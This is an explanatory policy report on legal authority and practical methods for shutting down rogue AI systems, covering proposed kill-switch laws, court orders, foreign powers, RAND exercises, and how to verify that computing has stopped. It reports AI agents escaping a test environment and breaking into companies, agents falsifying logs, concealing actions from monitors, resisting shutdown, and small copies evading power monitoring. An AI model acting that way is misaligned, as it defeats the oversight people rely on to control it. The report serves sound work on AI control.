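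Under the export rules, showing a foreigner in the United States a program's source code can count as an export, but sharing the version that a computer runs does not, even though engineers can sometimes work backward from that version to the source code. This is a close parallel to distillation, in which a company copies a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The parallel weakens the reply Commerce could make that foreign companies can copy a model this way. Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23.

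Even a lawful export order would be a poor way to shut down a model in an emergency. It restricts only foreigners' access, so Anthropic could presumably have kept both models running for American customers and staff. The order led to a general shutdown because Anthropic chose to cut off everyone. The shutdown is good evidence of how quickly a cooperative company can comply, even with an order it disagrees with, but the order would not have stopped a copy that Anthropic didn't control.

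### Other emergency laws

People often suggest that the president could use existing emergency powers against a rogue AI system. The main candidates all fit badly.

| Law | What it allows | Why it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | Commerce can require licenses for exports of sensitive technology | Answering a prompt may not be an export, and Americans can keep using the system |
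| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The president can block transactions involving foreign interests | The threat must come largely from abroad |
| Communications Act, section 706 | The president can close facilities for wire communication | It requires a war or a threat of war |
| Defense Production Act | The president can direct materials, services and facilities to national defense | Congress wrote it to get things produced, not to stop them |
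| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | The Energy Department can order changes in how companies generate and deliver electricity | It is meant for electricity emergencies, and sites with backup power keep running |

The economic powers act also bars the government from controlling "informational materials", a limit Harvard Law Review discusses, and a model's answers arguably qualify. An existing executive order on foreign threats to communications technology also provides little authority for a shutdown, because it concerns imports.

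Suppose an American company's AI agent, running in Virginia, is attacking American hospitals. The case involves no export, foreign party, war or electricity shortage. A president might still invoke one of these laws and let the courts decide later whether it applied, and the company might comply, as Anthropic did. A utility or landlord with no connection to the agent would have more reason to consult its lawyers before complying.

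### The route through the courts

The courts are the realistic way to force a shutdown, as Colgan and colleagues concluded. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing from the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order lasts up to 14 days, but the judge can extend it. It binds the company, its employees, and anyone who knows about the order and is actively helping the company.

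The government still needs a legal claim, a defendant and evidence. Prosecutors have plenty of possible claims when an agent breaks into computers, but they have to work out which company to name as the defendant. In Colgan and colleagues' example, the developer, the firm that adapted the model and the owner of the building are three different companies.

In April 2011, a federal court in Connecticut authorized a similar shutdown. It let the government take over the servers that controlled Coreflood, a network of computers infected with malicious software, and send the infected machines a command that stopped the malware. The machines' owners did not have to do anything. Investigators had located the control servers before they went to court, but officials trying to shut down a rogue AI agent might not know where it is running.

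An unwilling company can cause long delays. In February 2016, a judge ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order for about six weeks, until the FBI found another way in. A court would probably enforce a shutdown order faster, because switching something off is simpler than writing new software. The government might get an order within hours if it had an application prepared and a judge on call, but otherwise a day or more seems likely. Officials would still have to deliver the order to someone able to carry it out.

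### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), sponsored by Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas), has been before the House since July 23, 2026. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown.

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at current US cloud prices. At the March 2026 rental price of $2.82 an hour for an H100 chip, $100 million pays for about 35 million chip-hours, or 100,000 chips running for 15 days. The bill applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

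The secretary could issue an order after determining that one of these incidents had occurred outside structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
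- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The secretary would act through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, neither of whom could veto the order. The order would have to be proportionate, and could range from suspending a single account to shutting down the whole system. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, tell users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then verify this through an audit, an inspection or the system's data.

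A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider the order. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The system would stay off in the meantime. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision and no expiry date for the order.

The fine for defying an order could reach $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. That is more than the estimated $12 million a day that Anthropic earned from running its models in 2025, though probably less than it earns now. The department would have to hold a hearing before imposing the fine. The bill also lets the attorney general sue, which would be a more useful threat in an emergency.

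#### What the bill would miss

The revenue test could exclude the newest models. A model released in June 2026 earned nothing in 2025, so on a strict reading its operator would not be covered until 2027 at the earliest. On a looser reading, revenue from the developer's earlier models might count. The secretary could settle this by rule, because the bill requires the department to update its definitions every year.

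The mid-sized firm in the example by Colgan and colleagues would almost certainly earn too little to qualify. The model's developer probably would qualify, but it has no operational control over the firm's agent. The bill gives the secretary no power over the landlord or the utility, so an order might reach only a company that couldn't carry it out.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not have covered the Hugging Face incident either, because the incident began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The testing exemption arguably would not apply, since the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of exempt testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs when they broke into another company. It is harder to argue that the bill would cover an unreleased model.

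The mismatch is less surprising because the text on Lieu's website is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The incident helped draw attention to the bill, but it can't have shaped that draft much.

#### Its chances in Congress

In late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unfinished bills expire. He could reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers and he will hold the fourth-highest post in their House leadership.

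President Trump could still block the bill. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that before the midterm elections he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. Giella also notes that AI is one of the few subjects with support from both parties, and the bill has a Republican sponsor.

In the Senate, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked on September 16 for unanimous approval of his AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to build a way for humans to shut down their systems. Any single senator can block such a request, and fellow Republican Rand Paul did (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*), so the full Senate never voted on the bill.

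Two other House bills would affect shutdowns indirectly. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency develop ways to track AI agents, identify who built them and revoke their access. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), as introduced, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that are stricter than the federal rules. Lieu accepts federal rules that override weaker state laws but opposes preventing states from setting stricter ones. This dispute matters most to California.

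### California's plan

In 2024, California's legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), which would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a covered model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Newsom returned to the idea after the incidents of summer 2026. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), issued in September, cites AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security protocols. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026), released on September 23, lists work toward a "kill switch" among the experts' tasks.

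The resulting recommendations were published on November 18 in the report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and companies would have to develop shutdown procedures and have them verified, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the state would use this power when a company refused to contain its system. Large developers would have to demonstrate that they could shut down their models, and they would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident.

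None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills starting December 7, and Newsom leaves office in January. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with legislators to put "real shutdown authority into law".

An order from California could be effective because many leading developers are based there. But the largest AI campuses are in other states, and California officials can't send inspectors into a building in Indiana or Tennessee, so they would depend on the company to send the shutdown command. A developer might also argue that one state can't switch off a service for the whole country, and a court would have to decide.

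### The European Union, Britain and China

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

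This power covers whether a model can be offered on the market, so it works more like a product recall than an emergency stop. A provider could withdraw a model from European customers and still run it in a European data center for its own research. The act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so an incident like the one at Hugging Face raises much the same question under EU law as under US law.

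Britain has a broader emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets the government make temporary regulations that prohibit activities or requisition property if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including by disrupting energy supplies or communications. The government can act when such an event is about to happen, whereas the American bill requires an incident to have occurred. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers did not use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so they would probably hesitate to use them for one data center.

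China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators order a provider to suspend its service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or if the violation is serious. Its Cybersecurity Law also allows temporary limits on network communications in a particular area during a major security incident, with approval from the State Council, the country's cabinet. These powers mainly concern illegal content and public order, but their wording is broad. Chinese companies would probably find it much harder than American ones to challenge an order in court.

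| Power | Who decides | Who must obey | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | Large companies that offer AI systems to others | In a House committee |
| California's recommendations | State officials | AI companies | No law yet |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Providers of general-purpose models | In force |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Ministers, with later approval by Parliament | Potentially anyone in the UK | In force, but not specific to AI |
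| China's generative AI rules | Regulators | Providers of services to the public | In force |

### Power over a provider and power over a building

Most of these powers apply to the company that provides the model. They work well for stopping a model that its developer still controls, because one order can cover every site where the developer runs it. The order can also be narrow enough to stop the model without affecting other customers.

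Officials with legal authority over a building can order it shut down without knowing who owns the model or whether its developer is cooperating, but they need its address. They also have to deal with each site separately, and shutting down a building cuts off service to everyone else who uses it.

The American bill may not cover cloud companies that sell other developers' models. Epoch AI estimates that their combined sales of Claude were about $1 billion in 2025, so it isn't clear whether any one of them reached the bill's $500 million threshold for Claude. An order to Anthropic alone might leave the copies on their servers running unless Anthropic could persuade them to stop those copies. Congress could fix this by letting the secretary send the same order to anyone who hosts the model, regardless of how much they earn from it.

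Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals more broadly for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. This criticism is mostly fair to the American bill, although the bill's requirement to maintain a working shutdown capability partly addresses the problem.

### The dispute over who should decide

#### Speed and due process

The bill's sponsors want an order to take effect before any appeal. Lieu argues that the June order supports their case, because the government had to improvise with a trade law whose only options were inaction and a worldwide shutdown. In this view, a statute with thresholds and graduated steps would protect companies better than the current situation.

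In June, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). The June order did badly by that standard because the government did not publish it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) initially had to rely on Anthropic's description. Bloomberg published the letter four days after Anthropic received it.

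The Constitution can allow the government to order a shutdown before holding a hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal officials immediately halt mining that endangered the public, partly because owners could get a prompt review afterward. Mining is an imperfect comparison for AI, because a mining inspector can usually point to the hazard, while evidence that an AI system is pursuing its own goals may be technical, secret and disputed.

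A reasonable compromise would be for a shutdown order to expire after a short period, such as three days, unless a judge extended it. Officials could act immediately, and a company that was wrongly shut down would not have to wait indefinitely for a court to rule.

#### Abuse for political ends

Officials who can switch off an AI company's main product can also use that power to punish the company. Stan said the catch in the bill was that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power. Even without issuing an order, the administration's officials would have great influence over a developer that had criticized them or competed with a company they favored.

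The bill offers some protection against bad orders by requiring the secretary to identify a specific incident, report to Congress and defend the order in court. These safeguards would not prevent a bad order from taking effect, but they would make it riskier to issue. Rejecting the bill would not stop the administration from seeking shutdowns, since in June it got two models shut down without any such law.

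A contributor to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* warns that shutdown power is open to abuse if it is too concentrated, but useless in an emergency if it is divided among too many people. Requiring the commerce secretary or the intelligence director to agree, not just give advice, would be a modest change and should add only minutes if those officials have deputies on call.

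#### Unclear triggers

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, find it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The American bill specifies fairly well who would use it, but much less well when a shutdown would be justified, because "concealment" and "loss of control" could describe minor events. For example, they might cover a coding agent that hid a shortcut from a monitor, even if nobody was harmed.

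The sponsors could reply that a narrow definition would make officials wait for deaths before acting, and that the proportionality requirement limits how they can respond to a minor event. These are good reasons to keep the broad triggers for mild measures, such as suspending an account. A full shutdown could require evidence of serious harm, or of a credible and immediate risk of it.

Others doubt that the government needs a shutdown power yet. Bill Gates, quoted by Giella, says AI systems can't yet seize computers and resist shutdown, and he prefers mandatory monitoring. Rand Paul objected that Congress could kill innovation if it rushed to act before understanding the technology, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*.

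Gates has a point about the July incident, because OpenAI was able to stop its agents once it tried. But the June warning had not led to a stop, and monitoring helps only if someone acts on it. On innovation, a supporter quoted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office expects developers who can shut down their agents to release products faster and win more customers. That may be true of some developers, but there would be less need for a law if it were true of all of them.

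#### Sites and users in other countries

An order to an American provider can affect users in other countries. The June order cut off British users without warning, as the industry group NEPIC complained, and British officials had no say in it. Foreign governments and hospitals that rely on American models therefore have a strong interest in how the US government uses this power.

An order has much less reach when a copy runs on someone else's computers abroad. The American bill would let the department investigate outside the United States where other laws allow it, but an investigator can't turn off a server in another country without local help. A British or Indian court might also rule that an American order doesn't bind a local data center.

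Most of the largest known AI campuses are in the United States, so American authority would cover much of the problem, though less once copies of an AI system had spread abroad. Countries could agree in advance to recognize one another's emergency requests for a few days while their own officials examined the evidence.

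## Planning, rehearsing and confirming a shutdown

Officials with clear legal authority over an AI system would still need to know whom to call, what to ask for and how to tell whether the shutdown had worked. Most work on these problems so far consists of written plans and discussion exercises.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND, an American research organization, ran one of the most detailed exercises four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes each run as a two-hour discussion in which players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis.

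Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, seven of them very senior. The others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied from one official among 12 players in the third run to all 11 players being officials in the fourth.

In the first turn, the players learned that a huge cyberattack had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were reported around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, investigators had confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents had spread worldwide and were taking over factories, and nobody knew why.

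In the first turn, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter China from moving against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do both. Smith and colleagues don't report how long the players took to decide, so the exercise doesn't show how much delay this uncertainty would cause.

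The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever the attacker was, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised. Officials could therefore start isolating a suspect site before investigators had identified the attacker.

But the players doubted that the government could do this on a large scale. They wanted a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug, but had to start from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which names whole industries. They also wanted a plan to find, track and shut down compromised systems, and said the United States had not done the thinking needed to write one. Players in one run noted that the rogue AI would probably have compromised the communications needed to organize a response.

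The scenario raised the option of shutting down digital systems, so it is less surprising that players asked for a shutdown plan. The exercise is useful evidence of what experienced officials think is missing, but it can't show how fast a shutdown would be, because players never had to call a real operator or find a real breaker.

### Deciding when to act

A plan also has to specify when to use it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. OpenAI has since adopted its 30-minute rule, but that covers only one company. The AI Kill Switch Act lists possible triggers but is not law.

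Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write procedures for escalating a concern and practice them regularly. They warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem.

Early detection is difficult partly because a serious cyber incident can look routine at first, as RAND's *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents* points out. The June 2026 warning at OpenAI was one example.

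Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes matching containment measures to the severity of the incident. Staff could then look up an agreed response instead of debating one during the incident, although they would still have to judge how severe it is.

Governments have considered this kind of planning for some time. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) applies lessons from counterterrorism and pandemic planning to the US government's readiness for AI threats, including loss of control. In April 2025, Chinese president Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) finds that the safety policies of leading AI developers fit well with the preventive stages of China's emergency system. Those policies require tests before release and measures planned in advance, so they help less once a system is out of control.

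### If copies have spread around the world

Shutting down a site doesn't stop copies of the AI system that are running elsewhere. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers the extreme case of a catastrophic AI that has spread worldwide. He examines three things the United States might do quickly on its own, and concludes that none is likely to be reliable:

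- **Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space.** Covering a tenth of the Earth's land might take about 150 explosions. Buildings would shield many computers, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack.
- **A global internet shutdown.** This would disrupt essential services everywhere, and the internet has so many alternative routes that the shutdown would probably be incomplete.
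- **Another AI that hunts the first.** This idea is speculative, and people could lose control of the second AI too.

Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centers, though he thinks they are probably an important part of any overall strategy. His findings are therefore a reason to prepare those measures and use them before copies spread.

### What to prepare in advance

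The 2025 paper by Barnett and colleagues lists four kinds of emergency measure. Authorities would trace the hardware running a rogue AI, for example through its internet address. They would slow its spread by having cloud, financial and online work services check their customers' identities more strictly. Last-resort shutdowns might extend to parts of the electrical grid. Stock markets, power grids and supply chains would have safeguards to keep failures from spreading.

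Barnett and colleagues consider it technically fairly simple to shut down an AI that runs only in data centers. The shutdown could still be slow, since electricians might need seven hours to disconnect one large campus by hand. Tracing the AI could be much harder, and they warn that it may be effectively impossible.

A register of data centers would help with tracing. Barnett and colleagues propose registered sites where inspectors would check the chip inventories. They see no technical obstacle to inspections, but think moving the chips into fewer sites would take significant effort.

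The paper doesn't cover contact lists, tested procedures or legal orders drafted in advance, but earlier incidents and contracts show why officials would need all three.

| Preparation | What it should include | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Register of sites | Operators, tenants, chip owners and every source of power | One New Jersey data center had 62 gas generators without permits |
| Contacts | Someone at each company who can order a stop at any hour | CoreWeave may suspend OpenAI's service at OpenAI's request, but someone has to make the request |
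| Tested procedure | The order of the steps, including canceling jobs before cutting power | Some Google jobs in London couldn't respond to cancellation until the power came back |
| Draft legal orders | The legal claim and evidence needed, with blanks for the company and address | The June 2026 order to Anthropic relied on a rule about military-intelligence users |

The register and contact list would be valuable to attackers, so officials should restrict access to them. They should also keep paper copies in case their computers are compromised. Companies need a way to check that a shutdown request is genuine, such as calling back on a number they already have, so that an impostor can't shut down a site by phone.

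AI chips that run only with a valid authorization could reduce the need for phone calls. Axios describes a 2024 proposal for such chips from the Center for a New American Security. Existing versions aren't yet secure enough to withstand sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

Organizations that rely on AI also need plans for a forced shutdown, as McEachran (2026) advises in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. If a hospital has practiced working without its AI tools, officials have one less reason to delay a shutdown.

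### Confirming that the computing has stopped

An operator's own logs are weak evidence that an AI system has stopped. The system might falsify them, as the agent does in the example by Colgan and colleagues. Even accurate logs can be incomplete, because they cover only the machines that staff know about. For example, OpenAI's sweep in July 2026 missed a checkpoint.

Officials therefore need evidence from equipment that the AI system can't alter. Barnett and colleagues mention electricity monitoring and satellite images as ways to confirm that a chip factory has closed. Both could also help confirm that a data center has shut down.

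The utility's meter is not enough by itself, because a site can switch to its own generators. An estimate of the power going to the computers has to include every source:

computing power = grid supply + on-site generation + battery output − power for cooling and other equipment

Power monitoring works well for confirming that a large training run has stopped. A run on 100,000 chips of the type in Microsoft's Fairwater racks would use about 210 megawatts, including supporting equipment, so its end would be obvious. A single copy of a trillion-weight model on eight such chips uses only about 17 kilowatts. If the storage, lights and remaining cooling at a halted site use 2 megawatts, and this varies by 3 percent, or 60 kilowatts, then three copies of the model, using 51 kilowatts, could go unnoticed.

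| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Grid meter | The site has stopped drawing grid power | Generators or batteries may be running |
| Power from all sources | Large jobs have stopped | A few copies may be too small to notice |
| Heat from the cooling equipment | Most of the computers are off or idle | A hall can stay hot long after the power is off |
| Internet traffic | The site is no longer serving users | A training run may need only internal links |
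| Inspectors inside the halls | Particular racks have no power | They may miss a room, or rely on the operator to guide them |

Satellite images can sometimes show that the cooling equipment is off, as at the Alibaba campus in Zhangbei.

To rule out a small copy still running, someone has to go into the data center and test the racks for voltage. One of the operator's electricians, who knows the site, could do this with an outside inspector, who would be more independent. If the racks have to stay on for other customers, the inspector could compare each rack's power and network use with a list of approved jobs.

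Even a perfect inspection confirms only that one site has stopped. Officials would also have to check every other known site and watch for signs that the AI is still active, such as new break-ins at hospitals. An end to the attacks would be encouraging but not conclusive, because a surviving copy might be inactive.

### Lessons from other industries

Nuclear plants, chemical plants and stock exchanges all have ways to stop quickly, and they practice using them.

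In a nuclear emergency, control rods drop into the reactor within seconds and stop the chain reaction. Operators practice this in simulators of their control rooms and can shut down the reactor without an executive's approval. Every two years, US plants also hold a large exercise with state and local authorities, and federal officials evaluate it. The drills continue past the point where the reactor stops because the fuel still needs cooling.

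Feldgoise and colleagues cite the automatic safety systems at refineries and chemical plants. These systems are normally separate from the ordinary controls, but separation does not always protect them. In 2017, malware known as Triton reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Engineers can test some emergency valves without stopping production by closing them partway to check that they move.

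US stock exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent in a day, and again at 13 percent. At 20 percent, they close until the next day. They halted trading under these rules four times in March 2020. Exchanges and their largest members test the halts together, because a halt works only if every exchange stops at the same time.

Several of these practices would suit data centers. The engineer on duty could have authority to stop a dangerous job without calling an executive. Operators could keep the shutdown controls on a separate network and test one hall at a time, much as chemical plants test a valve by moving it only partway. Competing cloud companies could hold joint drills, with outside evaluators, to prepare for a case where one developer's model runs on all their machines.

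The automatic triggers are harder to copy because loss of control has no agreed measurement comparable to a pressure reading or a stock index. An AI system might also try to prevent its own shutdown or run copies of itself in another country, which a reactor can't do. A successful data center drill with a cooperative test program is therefore only weak evidence that a shutdown would work on a system that resists.

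### Shutdown drills in 2026

No company or government appears to have publicly reported a drill in 2026 that shut down an AI campus or a cloud region. A private drill could easily have escaped notice, since companies have little reason to announce one.

The exercises that became public did not test how to shut down an AI system. In July, members of Congress discussed how to respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks during a crisis over Taiwan, according to DiMolfetta's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026). Senior leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have been rehearsing for a backlash from the public and Washington after an AI catastrophe, according to Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026).

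METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses, Axios reports. Anthropic has fixed some of them. No one seems to have tested a shutdown as realistically or thoroughly, although California's proposal that large developers demonstrate one could change that.

Cloud companies practice for emergencies. Google's *Emergency Response* recommends regular hands-on training and accepts that it may reduce uptime. But the companies usually practice keeping a service running when something fails. A shutdown drill would need to test whether the service stays off, and would fail if it came back by itself in another region.

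*Train as you fight* (West and Gologorsky, 2026) argues that checklists and response plans are not enough without realistic exercises. A realistic drill would begin without warning, perhaps on a Sunday night, and use the real contact list. It would end only when someone outside the operator's team had confirmed that the computing had stopped.

Cost is a weak reason to avoid simple drills. At the March 2026 rental price, pausing a 100,000-chip training run for half an hour twice a year would cost about $380,000, or about 0.015 percent of the chips' $2.5 billion annual rental cost. A drill that cut the power would cost more and could damage equipment, so operators might try it on one hall first.

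One successful drill is weak evidence that a shutdown method is reliable. A method that works 90 percent of the time has almost a 5 percent chance of passing 29 drills in a row, so an operator would need about 29 straight successes to be fairly confident that its method works more than 90 percent of the time. With a drill every three months, one site would need more than seven years. Thirty sites could run enough drills in a single round, but the result would apply to all of them only if they had similar equipment and equally well-trained staff.
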